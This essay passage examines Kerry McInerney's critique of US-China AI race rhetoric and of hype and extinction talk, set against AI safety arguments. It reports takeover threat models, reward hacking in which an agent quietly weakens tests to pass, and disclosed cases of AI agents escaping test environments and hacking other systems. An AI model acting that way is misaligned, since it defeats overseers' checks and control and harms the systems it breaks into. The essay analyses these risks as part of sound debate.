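The Cold War supports this side of the argument. Commentators who call a Chinese breakthrough a "Sputnik moment" are referring to America's rivalry with the Soviet Union, which was just as zero-sum and did not depend on fear of Asians. So arms race talk doesn't require anti-Asian racism. The panic about Japan suggests that anti-Asian fear can also spread when there is no military threat. Because China is both a military rival and an old target of American racism, the two causes are hard to separate. A researcher could try by randomly sampling American articles about Chinese and Russian technology, hiding the country names, and asking readers to mark each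 passage that attributes a government's conduct to its people's culture.

In the essay, McInerney said that she did not aim to defend Chinese AI policy "in any way", and in the article she calls criticism of China's authoritarian government legitimate. She argues that critics should explain Beijing's actions by its political and economic incentives and its racial ideologies, not by a cultural essence. For example, instead of Smith's sentence about docile citizens, a writer could say that Chinese citizens have few ways to stop the state from collecting their data, which is just as critical and which a reader can check.

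Some people who take the rivalry very seriously already write this way. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes the competition between the two superpowers as a real and "barely controlled" race, but it blames poor leadership on both sides and calls China's leader a Marxist-Leninist, a description of his politics.

The reply improves the language but doesn't settle the policy, because an official could follow all of McInerney's advice about wording and still block the sale of advanced chips to China. Her argument would affect that decision only if racial fear had led Americans to overestimate China. She has a precedent for Americans overestimating a rival, though not for race being the cause. Haydn Belfield, who worked with her at Cambridge, and Christian Ruhl argue that America built too many nuclear weapons because it wrongly believed that first the Nazis and then the Soviets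 were ahead.

### Race talk in 2025 and 2026

The rhetoric grew louder in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that surprised many Americans. In *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, Povolny (2025) quotes the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". Povolny shares McInerney's objection to the civilisational framing but thinks the real driver of the race is profit.

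Many recent critics make a similar point about money and power. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI race had already described companies and security officials using the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules. Contributors to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describe a lobbyist and advertisers later invoking China to support a moratorium on state regulation of AI. The contributors object that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that rivals quickly copy whatever the leader learns.

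Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) gives another explanation for the winner-takes-all language. After the release of ChatGPT, some US officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Someone who believes this would want to beat any rival, whatever its culture. This is a problem for McInerney's account, because she treats zero-sum language as a sign of civilisational thinking when it may come from a theory about the technology. But that theory also has roots in storytelling. At a Washington conference in April 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell said he had read about such ideas in science fiction as a young man and never expected them to become central to the American debate on AI (Kuo, *The China Debate We're Not Having*, podcast, 2026).

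By 2026 people were also bringing China into arguments that had little to do with it. According to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, some blamed Chinese propaganda for local opposition to American data centres, a theory that experts called far-fetched. Allies of the tech industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scholars. Semafor also cites a WIRED report that a group backed by tech figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.

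The payments are more direct evidence of a motive than anything in McInerney's article, and they suggest a commercial or political one. They don't rule out her explanation, since an old racial fear may persuade people more easily than a new one. But critics who write about lobbying can name the people who paid for the message. To support her explanation, McInerney would need evidence about the audience, such as an experiment testing whether the same warning alarms Americans more when the rival is Chinese than when it is Russian.

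## Hype, extinction risk and present harms: where McInerney and AI safety researchers part

McInerney objects to exaggeration both in talk of a race with China and in predictions that AI will save the world or end it. In the University of Auckland interview, she said it was easy to feel "overwhelmed" by both kinds of prediction. She enjoys helping people "thread the needle between these two extremes" and doesn't want them to see AI as inevitable. She sometimes feels hopeless herself, though about the harm AI already does and the power of a few large companies rather than about extinction.

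Those remarks concern how the warnings affect people. McInerney doesn't appear to have published a sustained argument about whether the warnings are true. Her public work is mostly about other dangers. The listing for her broadcast on whether feminism can fix the internet (Metacast's *Forward Thinking*, 2024) mentions deepfakes, the fear of losing jobs to AI, and companies that profit from abusive content.

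### What McInerney and Drage have said about extinction

McInerney discussed existential risk at more length in an earlier episode of the podcast The Good Robot, *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*. The guests, two humanities scholars, had written a book criticising the study of existential risk and especially the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped found the field. McInerney told them that most of its key thinkers had not grappled with race and colonialism "in any meaningful sense". Her example was famine in the British Empire, which people still don't see as an existential risk to the groups that suffered it. She also said that people discussing AI tend to cast China as the threat and white men in Silicon Valley as the people at risk.

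Bostrom's definition leaves out disasters from which humanity as a whole could recover. A defender could say that the definition only sorts disasters and doesn't make a famine victim's death matter less. Schuster and Woods had already responded to that defence, saying that the field's founding texts treat past genocides as blips in a longer story. Drage found some of the language hard to read.

The famine example is a good reason to write more carefully about past atrocities, but it doesn't affect how likely an AI catastrophe is. An AI that killed everybody would also kill the descendants of famine survivors. Colonial history may even make the warnings easier to believe. Safety writers sometimes use the Spanish conquest of the Americas to illustrate what can happen when one side has far better technology.

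A related objection, about consent, is harder to answer, and a safety researcher could accept it in full. Schuster described a lecture in which a well-known existential risk scholar suggested learning to make volcanoes erupt on command to cool the planet. The lecturer did not mention asking the people who live beside the volcanoes, many of them Indigenous. AI companies are in a similar position if their products carry even a small risk of catastrophe, since almost nobody who bears that risk agreed to it.

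The guests also conceded that the field had changed and that many people in it now do ordinary policy work on future threats without adopting Bostrom's philosophy. So criticism of Bostrom's hope that humans will merge with machines doesn't apply to most current warnings. One guest also wrongly said that some people put the chance of AI driving humans extinct this century at one in six. That appears to be the estimate for all existential risks combined by the philosopher Toby Ord, whose figure for AI alone was one in ten.

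Drage ended the episode by remarking that "the slow violence of capitalism is not as sexy" as sudden existential crises. The publisher's description of her later book, *What If We Got AI Right?* (2026), makes a stronger claim that could be tested, that obsessions with utopia and apocalypse "thwart efforts to make meaningful change" in the industry. By contrast, McInerney's worry in the Auckland interview was that people feel overwhelmed.

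### Bender and Hanna on hype, and Cave on intelligence

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are more dismissive than either host. They were guests on The Good Robot episode *Why You Shouldn't Believe the AI Hype*, which AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2024) featured that February. Hanna defined hype as excitement about a technology that plays on the fear of missing out and that people stir up mostly to sell things. She added that people who spread hype, unlike sellers of snake oil, "get high on their own supply". Bender called text from large language models "useless" because it expresses nobody's ideas, and she wanted people to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

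Extinction didn't come up in that conversation. Bender and Hanna have since been blunt about it on their podcast, which they started to mock a long blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a contributor to McInerney and Drage's essay collection. The description of *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) presents Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on AI's existential threat as part of a "descent into doomerism". Their book *The AI Con* appeared in 2025, and the summary of a New Books Network interview about it, *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, "The AI Con"*, refers to a "looming social, cultural, and knowledge catastrophe". Evidently they think AI safety researchers are forecasting the wrong catastrophe, and don't object to such forecasts in general.

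Hanna's definition suits a sales pitch better than a warning, because someone who wants a product banned is unlikely to be trying to sell it. Whether McInerney's phrase "negative hype" is fair to the warnings therefore depends on what AI can do.

Stephen Cave, who directs the Leverhulme Centre, offers a different reason for suspicion. In The Good Robot's *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, he told McInerney that philosophers such as Locke and Kant wrote about reason as something everybody has. Intelligence, which people have in different amounts, became prominent only in the late nineteenth century. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", devised early tests of mental ability to find out who should have more children. American psychologists who shared Galton's beliefs helped get 1.75 million army recruits tested around the First World War, and ranked races by intelligence, with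 northern Europeans at the top. By the time John McCarthy and others named the field "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s, Americans were used to the idea that the most intelligent should run things.

McInerney agreed that people had come to "fetishize intelligence", and added that ideas about class and disability had shaped eugenics too. Neither of them argued that fear of superintelligence is mistaken. The safety argument requires only a system that is better than people at particular things, such as finding flaws in software, planning or persuading. It doesn't rely on a single scale of intelligence, let alone of human worth, so it wouldn't be refuted by a critic who said that only people raised on such rankings would assume that a cleverer being must end up in charge.

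### The case for taking the risk seriously

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the claim that engineers grow modern AI rather than design it. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well. They understand the procedure, but they can't tell from the finished numbers what the system will aim for.

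Training can select only for behaviour, so two systems with different aims will look the same if both behave well during training. They may still act differently in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but whose descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. The two argue that if a system far more capable than people had aims even slightly different from the intended ones, it would pursue them at humanity's expense, even without malice.

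Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is less certain of disaster but thinks it could come soon. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores, which don't always mean that they helped people, and that models are learning to game the grading. For example, if a company rewards an agent whenever a program passes its tests, the agent can earn full marks by repairing the program or by quietly weakening the tests.

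The comparison with evolution is imperfect, because engineers can inspect, test and retrain a model, whereas evolution followed no plan. The last step of the argument is the least certain, because a system with the wrong aims could still fail to defeat everybody who tried to switch it off. But the argument doesn't rest on Bostrom's hopes for a transhuman future or imply that AI is inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anybody from building superintelligence, which is refusal on a much larger scale than McInerney has in mind.

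### Are forecasts of very capable AI hype?

By late 2026, the evidence on what AI can do largely supported the forecasters. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Later that month, OpenAI's AI disproved an assumption that many computer scientists had relied on about how slow certain calculations must be, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

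These results are a problem for Bender's claim that synthetic text is useless, because a proof can be correct even if nobody meant it. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, which works on such checking.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, a process that people who expect very rapid progress have long predicted.

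The evidence about control is less clear than the evidence about ability. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg. The companies' barriers therefore failed against systems they were supposed to be studying safely, but it doesn't follow that the agents wanted freedom or power. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, holds that AIs pose risks even though they are not going rogue. An agent's motive may not matter much to the victim of a hack, but it matters a great deal when forecasting a takeover, because an agent that overreaches during one task is much less dangerous than one that keeps working against its owners.

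"Hype" is therefore a poor word for the forecasts of capability, and McInerney's case would be stronger if she stopped using it for them. The word may still turn out to fit Christiano's three-year figure. Mathematics has right answers and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while taking power from governments would involve opponents who fight back and problems nobody has specified. The new results make a takeover easier to imagine, but they don't establish how likely it is.

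They don't vindicate the optimists McInerney criticises either. A model can prove theorems without making hiring any fairer.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of AI safety say that the focus on extinction risk draws attention away from present harms. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that "catastrophizing about the future" steers investors towards philosophers who study AI's future threats. It calls for more attention to people living now and to feminist work on how AI oppresses them.

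Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the distraction claim as it applies to public opinion. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. If the distraction claim were right, people who read about catastrophe should have worried less about harms such as bias and misinformation.

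In Hoes and Gilardi's study, headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not change concern about present harms. Whichever headlines they saw, people were considerably more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. The sample was large and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, so this is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks.

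The experiments can't show what happens to money or politicians' time, which are limited. A minister who spends an afternoon on extinction risk can't spend it on hiring software, however worried she is about both. The experiments also used only a few headlines, which may affect people less than years of news coverage. The funding argument in BMJ is still open, but it depends on what donors would otherwise have done. Schuster and Woods named Elon Musk and Skype's Jaan Tallinn among the people who have put millions into existential risk research. Studies of racial bias lost out only if that money would otherwise have gone to them, rather than to something unrelated such as rockets.

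A researcher could examine grants from foundations that fund both kinds of work, or check whether the number of parliamentary questions about discrimination falls after a prominent extinction warning. Until someone does, the claim on the back of Drage's book that these obsessions "thwart" reform remains a hypothesis, and the best-tested version of it has failed.

### Do the warnings help the companies?

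In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball describes the story of AI destroying humanity as "imposed by the AI industry itself". O'Sullivan (2025) adds a motive in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, where he argues that tech "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

Such talk could help a company by advertising its product's power and justifying secrecy. In METR's assessment, for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may well have been the responsible choice, but it left the public relying on the word of Anthropic and METR about how fast a potentially dangerous technology was moving.

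But the warnings also cause problems for the companies. Reuters reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had themselves disclosed the agents' escapes. The tech industry's allies also attacked Sanders's panel, which they would have had little reason to do if such warnings were helping the industry. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would end the companies' main line of research.

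A selfish motive would not make the warning false either. A drug company profits from fear of the disease it treats, but patients can still have the disease. Hanna's remark about the industry's own supply suggests a more interesting explanation than a cynical plot, which is that executives may believe what they say. Even if they do, they stand to gain from it, so it is sensible to ask for evidence that outsiders can check.

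### Different problems, some shared remedies

Discrimination and loss of control can occur separately, so fixing one wouldn't fix the other. An AI hiring agent could treat every applicant fairly and still break into another company's computers, and a perfectly contained agent could still mark women down.

Present harms and an AI takeover also differ in how far they can be corrected. An employer that finds its software unfair can stop using it, compensate people and try something else, though rejected applicants may never get back the years they lost. A takeover would leave nobody able to correct it, so safety researchers put more weight on testing and containing a system before its release, and some want companies not to build it at all. Refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect anyone from somebody else's runaway agent, so McInerney's hope that people will feel free to use or refuse AI helps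 less here. Being free to refuse often does little for a job applicant either, unless a law requires the employer to offer another method.

Even so, the two problems share a cause. Amazon's recruiting tool learned its bias against the word "women's" from old hiring records, without anyone at the company writing a rule against it. This is a small, well-documented case of what Soares means by a system that people grow. McInerney would ask whose decisions those records preserved, Soares would ask how anybody could have known what the tool had learned, and an auditor needs both answers. Both concerns also apply to "value alignment", the effort to give machines human values. Schuster pointed out that humans have struggled to align their values with one another's, so even engineers who could make an AI reliably pursue any goal would still have to say who chooses it.

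Several remedies would serve both camps. Bender and her colleagues ask students who may join big technology companies to decide in advance what would make them quit or become whistleblowers, and to find trusted people to talk to away from company software. That advice could help a worker who has seen a biased product or an unsafe test. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely accepts that AI poses existential risks and argues that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. He counts extreme disruption to jobs among those risks, which goes well beyond Bostrom's definition, but McInerney could support taking on that power without settling what counts as an existential risk.

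The two sides agree most about the arms race. McInerney's article on it includes the objection that racing undermines safety, which is also one of the safety researchers' main complaints. Her own argument about race could also be useful to them. The worldwide halt that Soares wants would need China's agreement, and American leaders are unlikely to seek a deal with a country they regard as a hostile civilisation.
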